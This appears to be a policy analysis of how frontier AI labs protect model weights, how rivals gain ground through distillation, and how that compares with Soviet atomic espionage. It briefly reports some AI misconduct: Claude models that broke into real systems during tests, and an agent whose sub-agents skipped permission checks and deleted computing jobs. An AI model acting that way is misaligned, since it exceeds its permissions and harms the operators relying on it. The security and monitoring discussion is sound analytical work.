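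Given these drawbacks, there is a good case for ISL2 and most of ISL3 at any leading laboratory, since an intruder then gets much less from one stolen account and most research can go on as before. The case for ISL5 is weaker while a company needs hundreds of researchers who talk to each other. Dean expects that need to shrink as AI takes over more of the research. In his scenario, the number of people with privileged access falls to 200 and then to about 100 during 2027. But the AI systems doing the work would need access to the same secrets, so the company would have to put those systems in compartments too.

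## How well are the leading firms protected today, and what do governments require?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop criminal gangs and insiders. If so, neither firm can count on stopping even a standard operation by a leading cyber power.

The rating came from two people the newspaper did not name. In an account carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said it could not verify the story and that neither company had immediately responded to its questions. Outsiders would struggle to check such a rating because RAND (2024) offered its levels as guidelines, not a compliance regime, so nobody certifies them. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about a firm that meets only some of the SL3 measures.

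Two former officials spoke on the record. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council, has studied the companies' security and now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying that the two firms "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She wants them to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near the models. According to UDN, she also told the newspaper that these changes would slow the firms down and have a real economic cost. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

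Anthropic responded, without contradicting the rating, that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem.

In May 2024 RAND listed the measures it thought firms should adopt first, which included keeping fewer copies of the weights and using confidential computing. RAND said few firms had adopted them and all were feasible within a year. Two and a half years later, a rating at or just below SL3 would mean the firms have made some progress, but much less than RAND thought possible.

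### What Anthropic concedes about itself

Readers can reach a similar conclusion about Anthropic from the company's own risk report, without trusting the newspaper's unnamed sources. The report was published on 14 August 2026 and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It describes how Anthropic protects its weights under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is the company's own standard and not RAND's SL3. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the standard is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse and keep the weights from being obtained illicitly.

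Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to a security commentator's reading of the company's 186-page August report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 stops sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. The company adds that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop those attackers.

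Anthropic's February 2026 report defined sophisticated insiders as those "who have persistent access or can request time-limited access" to systems that process the weights. This includes any ordinary engineer who can request an hour's access, regardless of skill. ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders therefore covers the employees best placed to steal the weights. On its stated scope, ASL-3 falls short of SL3, which may be part of what Rosen meant by "not even fully".

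The defences may be better than the promise. The August report lists ten controls, nearly all of which also appear in the February one:

- a cap on outgoing data
- a second employee's approval for access to the weights
- a block on unapproved software on staff devices
- hardware security keys
- a rule that only approved company devices can log in to systems holding weights
- a block on writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter
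- a fresh login every hour for the most privileged accounts
- separation between networks of different sensitivity
- central monitoring that flags unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved network locations.

Several of these controls work together. If a hacker steals an administrator's digital key, the last control prevents him from using it on his own computer, so he has to break into an approved network first. The hourly login then limits how long he can use the key there. Requiring a second employee's approval also hinders a lone insider, though Anthropic does not promise to stop one.

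The ten controls include neither isolated networks nor confidential computing, both of which RAND expects at its higher levels. But the list covers only what Anthropic chose to publish, and in August the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. It may also have left some controls out entirely. Its October 2024 plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic 2026), included planting fake model weights to bait intruders and sweeping its offices for listening devices. Neither is on the public list, though Anthropic would have good reason not to disclose fake weights if it had planted them.

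Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computers at different providers, some with less mature security, which gives attackers more places to try. Better models also make attackers more capable. As the company makes it harder to abuse its models through legitimate accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The report also revealed a model that a state might particularly want, Model 2, which Anthropic describes as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic says it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). No customer can buy access to Model 2, so theft may be the only way for a rival to use it.

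### Would the company notice?

Anthropic's record of detecting breaches is mixed. The contractor breach that exposed Mythos Preview in April 2026 lasted about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is, though Anthropic shut the intruders out within 90 minutes of discovering it, and they got no model weights.

In a separate case, Claude models had internet access they were not supposed to have during a set of cybersecurity tests. Thezvi, an AI commentator, counts 141,006 test runs with this access, including three in which a model broke into real systems. Anthropic discovered the problem only in a later review, after a similar one at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes it to a misconfiguration at an outside testing company. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the servers where Anthropic keeps its weights, but it shows that a large amount of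 unexpected traffic can go unnoticed.

In the third case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and the company was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company found out because of the deletion, so it might not have noticed if an agent had only copied data.

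Anthropic has published goals that address some of this. Anthropic (2026) describes "moonshot" research projects on defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. One project has produced a prototype that signs every token passing through the company's internal systems, which would reveal tampering. So far it has caught one harmless glitch. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. The company grades itself on these goals and may change them.

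### How Anthropic's promises narrowed

Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the rare, highly skilled employee working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

The company argued that ASL-3 mainly addresses people who might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. That danger comes from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, and a trick for defeating the safeguards would reach far more of them than a theft would. It concluded that the few employees able to steal the weights add little to the risk. The argument is reasonable for that threat, but it doesn't apply to a state that wants the model for its own research or spying, because such a state needs only one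 copy and has no wish to share it.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. The old version committed the company to whatever safeguards would make its own models acceptably safe, regardless of what other developers did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is only a recommendation. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need it for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. For models that automate research, Anthropic itself plans the moonshot projects and thorough logging instead.

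Anthropic justifies this as a collective action problem, arguing that if it paused to build stronger defences while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. According to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the company's explanation, Anthropic also cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was "currently not possible". RAND wrote that about SL5, so it is a poor reason for not promising SL4.

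Anthropic's policy keeps some conditional commitments. If the company has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match them or delay until it can. Neither commitment applies in a close race where at least one rival lacks strong protections, which is probably the most likely situation. The company says it might still pause voluntarily.

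*The Checklist*, an earlier essay on what AI safety would involve, expected the next standard, ASL-4, to stop "all but the most sophisticated nation-state-level attacks". One reader objected that this was too weak, because the most sophisticated state attackers would target a model able to speed up AI research. The current policy no longer defines future levels by lists of controls, and instead leaves developers to argue that they can stop the relevant attackers.

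### What the other firms promise

The other leading developers have written similar policies, but some identify an attacker more clearly than others. Firms revise these documents often, so the dates in the table matter.

| Firm and document | Attackers it aims to stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 as described in August 2026 | Cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Excludes insiders with access to the weights, and states with several new software flaws |
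| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No stated grade; lists kinds of control for highly capable models | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Depends on the model, from RAND's SL2 to SL4 | Offers the levels as recommendations to the whole industry |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | No stated grade | For the most dangerous models, only what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
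| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" | Makes no claim about states |

Google DeepMind's framework is the most useful for planning because it ties RAND's security levels to what a model can do. The company recommends about SL2 for a model that could significantly help with a biological or cyber attack, and about SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic also recommends SL4 for automated research. Thiergart and colleagues would want SL5 for a laboratory in that position, so both companies would be one level short of that even if they followed their own recommendations.

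None of the five documents contains an unconditional promise to stop a standard operation by a leading cyber power. xAI's is the most explicit about which attackers it addresses.

### Who checks

A company's description of its defences is of limited value if nobody else can inspect them. Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the protections work. An outside expert must review the whole report only if it is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research.

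The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also ask for an outside review at any time. Thezvi notes that it did not do so for the August report and thinks it should next time. Such a review would still consist mostly of reading documents. The policy asks for reviewers experienced in testing models for dangerous abilities, and they may not be qualified to judge whether a foreign intelligence service could get into a data centre.

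OpenAI's framework lists regular audits by outside security firms among its controls. That is closer to what is needed, though the public doesn't see the results. None of these arrangements lets an outsider order a company to fix its security or stop training until it does so. Representative Khanna's letters are only requests for information, which the firms can decline.

### American rules and offers of help

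The US government has come closest to regulating the protection of weights through an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025. The rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most powerful models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations), but exempted models that anyone could download. It also set security conditions for storing controlled weights overseas. In May 2025, two days before firms had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

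A licence requirement doesn't prevent theft, because thieves won't apply for a licence. The storage conditions might have helped, because they would have bound the owner. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion essay, asked the new administration to consider similar requirements.

The US government has since relied mostly on voluntary measures. In April 2024, the NSA and its partners published advice on isolating the systems that store weights. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre where AI companies and the government would share information about threats, which The Cipher Brief had also called for. Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that many developers already have voluntary arrangements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation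 (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). The Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs its own channel for sharing information about threats.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor might well examine the security of the weights, but the accord is voluntary, so a company would not be breaking the law if it ignored the auditor's findings.

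Congress has done a little more. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI systems it buys, which could affect firms that contract with it. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would have the NSA write a voluntary playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft.

Binding rules on disclosure come from US states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must follow it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a firm can comply by following a modest plan but could be fined for falling short of an ambitious one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

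California also requires firms to report critical safety incidents, but counts a theft of weights as one only if it results in death or injury. A state that stole a model and ran it in secret would probably not trigger a report. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal law count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not it causes death or injury. This would be an improvement, although firms can report only the thefts they discover.

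### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest binding duty. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with tens of billions in revenue, that maximum is much larger than California's.

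The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The March draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final code has each company define which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. It is unclear how Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders fits with that requirement. The company could argue that controls such as two-person approval address insiders well enough, but the Commission would have to decide whether it agreed.

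| Measure | Does it bind the firms? | What it requires for weights |
|---|---|---|
| US export rule of January 2025 | No longer; the government withdrew it | A licence for export and security conditions for storage abroad |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | No legal duty |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A published plan, which the firm must follow |
| EU AI Act | Yes | "Adequate" cybersecurity |
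| EU code of practice | Only those that sign, and they can leave | A security goal that the firm defines |

None of these laws names a RAND level, and none says that a developer must be able to stop a foreign state.

China seems to worry more about people revealing secrets than about files being stolen. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip afterwards. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports to the company's owner. China has also restricted exports of some AI technologies since 2020, including the algorithms that recommend content to users.

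China's restrictions on its researchers make sense for a country whose leading developers publish many of their weights. Nobody needs to steal Kimi K3 because its weights are public, but the researchers who built it know how to make the next model. American firms, by contrast, keep their weights closed while their researchers change jobs and travel freely. China's restrictions would be hard to copy in a country where employees can leave, and they may also reduce the contact with foreign scientists that helps Chinese researchers.

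### Who should pay, and who should decide?

Security against states is expensive for a firm and slows it down, while much of the loss from a theft falls on the country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better defences cost a company $2 billion a year and cut the annual chance of a successful state theft from 10 per cent to 5. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, the defences save it an average of $500 million a year, which is less than it spends on them. If the same theft would cost the country $100 billion, they save the country an average of $5 billion a year, more than twice what they cost.

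The gap is probably widest for the kind of theft that states commit. An intelligence service that ran stolen weights in secret would take no customers from the firm, whereas a criminal who posted them online could ruin its business. Firms' own interests therefore justify defences against gangs and corporate spies, the attackers that Anthropic and xAI say they aim to stop. Another, simpler explanation for that focus is that states are much harder to stop.

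Competition discourages firms from improving security, since one that slows its research to do so may lose ground to one that doesn't. Security specialists cited by UDN blame the firms' weak defences on cost, competition and the lack of government involvement. A common legal requirement would remove some of the competitive pressure, because all the American firms would slow down together. Anthropic's policy recommends something similar, with outside bodies judging whether each developer's safety case is good enough. A legal requirement would not bind Chinese developers, however, so one that greatly slowed American research could shorten the lead it was meant to protect.

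There is less agreement on how much the government should run. The Cipher Brief calls for the president to designate advanced AI as critical infrastructure and put one agency in charge of helping to secure it. It warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than American leaders do. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions, and asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export law allow firms to share. The companies fund the organisation he speaks for, which is a reason for some caution, but the legal uncertainty he describes would hamper any scheme.

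Closer government control would create problems too. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers the laboratories depend on. A government that guarded the weights would be in a good position to use them. The recent intrusions involving Artex also suggest that government networks are not reliably safer.

Detailed rules would also become outdated, as RAND's two-day deadline for critical updates already has. Anthropic stopped defining future safeguards as lists of controls because it found them too rigid. The law could instead specify the kind of attacker a firm must be able to stop and let the firm choose how. Such a rule would last longer but be much harder for inspectors to enforce, because defences against a state are so difficult to test.

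Some government help would be useful whether or not officials end up running the laboratories. Rosen wants the government to give firms classified assessments of the threats they face and access to its security specialists. Firms would also benefit from government vetting and encryption equipment.

A legal minimum for security is easier to justify for unreleased models than for models on sale, because a firm can isolate an internal model without cutting off any customers. Isolation would still slow the firm's research somewhat, so the firm is unlikely to do it while its competitors do not.

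## What can rivals get without breaking in?

Rivals would keep catching up with the leading firms even if nobody could steal anything. A theft is worth only the time it saves, so its value depends on how quickly a model's abilities would spread without it. A rival can train its own model on the answers that a leading firm's model sells to customers (distillation), download open weights, read papers, hire a competitor's staff or make the same discovery itself.

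### What distillation can and cannot transfer

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, one model (the student) learns from the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to every possible next word. If the teacher put "rose" at 70 per cent and "grew" at 20, the student would learn both figures. Customers of a commercial model see only the word it produces. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that rivals therefore use the cruder method of training the student on the teacher's written answers alone.

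Developers routinely do this with their own models. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Google's cheap Gemini Flash models learn from its larger Gemini models.

A strong model can help with other parts of training too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists four uses: writing new training examples, writing out chains of reasoning, removing errors from existing data, and grading the student model's attempts. The reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Many American developers hide it for that reason, so a distiller may ask the model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. There may be other ways to get hidden reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that Xint had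 found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers move reasoning traces between models.

A rival that uses distillation still needs a base model, so it has to train one on a vast amount of text or start from somebody else's open weights. It also has to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the computing, and that they have to come from the rival's own model.

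The student's size also matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. All the students started as Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
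|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model scored about a seventh lower than R1 on MATH but nearly two-thirds lower on AIME, so the MATH score alone makes it look much closer to R1 in ability than it is.

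Epoch AI also tried to estimate how much computing distillation saves. Distilled models needed several times less initial training than undistilled models with similar GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less than those with similar MATH scores. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of tasks is several-fold but less than tenfold, though it says the evidence is patchy. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI), combined. If the guess is right, distillation would make up much of that disadvantage but not all of it.

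### What the American firms and agencies allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators. The letter, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, describes nearly 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba and calls the campaign the largest of its kind against Anthropic so far.

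| Accused firm | Exchanges with Claude | What the firm was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censor-proof replies to political questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning in multi-step work, software engineering, long tasks |

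Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from resellers. These run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of unrelated customers. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours it had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. A distiller can therefore gain access to a publicly sold model almost immediately.

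Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the firm's published product plans. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic published only totals, not its logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it used both the February post and the June letter to argue for tighter chip controls.

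But other firms have made similar claims. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning, but did not name those responsible.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies allege that the firms have sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. DeepSeek allegedly used the answers to help train R1 and V3, and the agencies object that its $5.6 million training cost figure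 leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Z.AI had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed them. The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data, so their advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

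### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. A spokesperson called the accusation baseless and distillation "a common practice", according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson said American companies' own reports show that they extensively distil Chinese models, accused Washington of double standards, and threatened countermeasures if it used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

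The ministry is right that distillation is common. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western laboratory that learned from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi when it built its own model, Inkling. But that laboratory could do so legally, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to train on their models' answers. The ministry objected to "unfair terms" and geographical restrictions in American user agreements, but it did not discuss the fraudulent accounts. Its defence of distillation in general is therefore more convincing than its denial of these particular campaigns.

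### How much did the campaigns help?

The evidence that the firms collected the answers is much stronger than the evidence of what they gained from them. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategies. Lambert thinks it is useful but not crucial.

Lambert estimated that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 billion to 400 billion tokens between them, most of them MiniMax's. For comparison, his own team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model. He concluded that the Claude data could noticeably improve a model's later training, but he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. So DeepSeek, the best-known firm on Anthropic's list, probably gained the least from the campaigns Anthropic described in February, though it may have got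 more from other American models.

A lot of data does not guarantee a better student. Researchers have often found that answers from a particular teacher made the student worse, and Lambert adds in a later essay, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the most capable one. He thinks distillation helps most when a firm enters a new field and needs a first set of good examples. After that, the firm still faces a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that distillation has come to matter less as reinforcement learning has grown.

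Lambert also judges from the release dates that Claude Fable 5 probably played no part in Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Older American models could still have contributed. Lambert is better placed than most to judge because he uses distillation to train models himself, but restrictions on it could make his work harder.

CNAS treats the campaigns themselves as evidence of a benefit, arguing that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for such capable firms to run them without one. That is probably true, but the benefit need not be large. Buying answers costs far less than building a data centre, so a firm short of chips might reasonably buy them for a modest improvement.

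CNAS also explains why nobody outside the firms can measure the benefit. The cleanest test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and science and worse at abstract puzzles, which might be because coding and science are easier to distil, or because Chinese firms concentrate on skills that make money.

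A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that distilled models do not match the originals but appear to do so on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can surpass the original in some respects if its developer adds enough training beyond distillation, but then less of its performance comes from distillation.

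### Can a firm stop it while selling the model?

The agencies advise firms to check customers' identities more carefully and to look for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

Individual accounts may look fairly normal. By Anthropic's figures, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, or only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. A firm therefore has to link the accounts, which the resellers work to prevent. Identity checks have limits too. Lawfare describes agents who travel to low-income countries to recruit real people to pass checks in person.

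The agencies also recommend making the answers less useful. A firm can limit how much reasoning it shows, vary the style, add controlled noise or quietly switch a suspected distiller to a weaker model. The noise can make answers less accurate for everyone, and some innocent customers will get the weaker model without knowing it. In an invented example, a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other accounts would flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 100,000 ordinary customers.

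Finally, the agencies want firms to share what they find. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, but cloud providers also hold some of the evidence. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to show their questions and answers to the model's developer. CNAS notes that if a distiller spreads its requests over several such services, each company has only a fragment of the evidence.

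These measures should make distillation slower and more expensive. Lambert doubts that anyone could stop it completely while the models are sold through many channels. A firm that considered the danger extreme could keep its best model for its own products or use it only internally, but it would lose revenue.

### Papers, hiring and independent discovery

Chinese developers publish many of their methods as well as their weights, so American firms and other Chinese firms can copy those methods. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can learn from that developer's model without approaching the American firm. Late starters have caught up quickly under these conditions. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that many Chinese companies needed only six months to come close to the best open models.

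Hiring spreads know-how too, and some researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, but Epoch AI points out that people also move towards the firms with the most computing power. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. On balance, hiring may favour the American firms.

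Sometimes a rival only needs to learn that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, spread even faster. OpenAI previewed the first one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's computing, but its figure for o1 is speculative. A technique can therefore reappear at a rival within months without a known break-in. It is unclear how much DeepSeek worked out independently, because OpenAI accused it of extracting o1's hidden reasoning and the American agencies say distillation helped to train R1.

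Even a rival that understands a new technique on the day of its release still has to test it and train a model. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long the training alone might take. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them most of the research.

### How many months behind are open models?

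Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to match it. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that this lag had stayed roughly constant. Longpre, quoted in Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, cites Epoch AI's research to put the lag at about three to six months. He also argues that it is shrinking drastically, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding.

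The index is only as good as the tests behind it. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories approach the tests in a way that makes their models look a little closer to the frontier than they are. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) tallies Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests but ahead of Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, so even the second figure may overstate how well Kimi K3 compares.

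The measured lag also covers only the time between public releases. If a firm used a model internally for four months before selling it, and an open model matched it three to six months after it went on sale, the firm's real lead was seven to ten months. Open models and Chinese models also overlap a lot but are not the same group. If Alibaba stopped publishing its best weights, the measured lag could grow without any Chinese firm falling behind.

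Computing power is the main reason to expect the gap to change. Epoch AI thinks Chinese firms are unlikely to narrow it much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because China struggles to make enough advanced chips. American firms may also extend their lead by running more copies of their best models on AI research. If they keep those models to themselves, rivals won't be able to distil them and public measurements won't include them.

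## How quickly did stolen weapons designs reach rival programmes?

Rivals catch up with AI developers within months partly because they can buy much of what they need or read it in published work. Governments guard weapons designs far more closely, which gives rivals more reason to steal them. A test explosion or first flight also shows when a rival had a working design, and court cases and opened archives sometimes show when the theft happened.

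The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-documented case. Historians can date fairly closely when spies gained access to the design, when they passed it on and when the Soviet Union had a working copy. They find it much harder to estimate when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without espionage, and therefore how much time the theft saved.

### What Soviet physicists already knew

Soviet physicists knew without help from spies that a bomb might be possible. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that RAND researchers reviewed Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 and concluded that the country's nuclear physics was then as advanced as anyone's. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says the physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that an explosive chain reaction needed only about ten kilograms of material.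 They built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly in 1940. Peierls used the same paper in the secret work that led Britain to take the bomb seriously. The German invasion of June 1941 then stopped the Soviet research.

A month later the British MAUD committee reported that a bomb would take about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and two or three years' work. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed on the report, which reached Moscow by October. Nobody there used it for about a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that information this good was a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, first saw the report in about November 1942.

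### The spies at Los Alamos

Later agents got into the American project itself. Its most important secret was implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence the method along with a sketch of the bomb, its components and its main dimensions.

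| Source | Position | What the Soviet Union received | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Agent in London | The MAUD report | 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British mission to the United States | The theory of gaseous diffusion (a way to enrich uranium) and the plutonium bomb design | Mostly 1944 to 1946 |
| Ted Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Bomb research and methods of separating uranium | 1944 to 1945 |
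| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Sketches of moulds for the shaped explosives, and a diagram of the bomb | 1944 to 1946 |
| Allan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Tiny uranium samples and a written report on the project | 1945 |
| Oscar Seborer | Engineer at Los Alamos | Information about the bomb's design | 1944 to 1946 |

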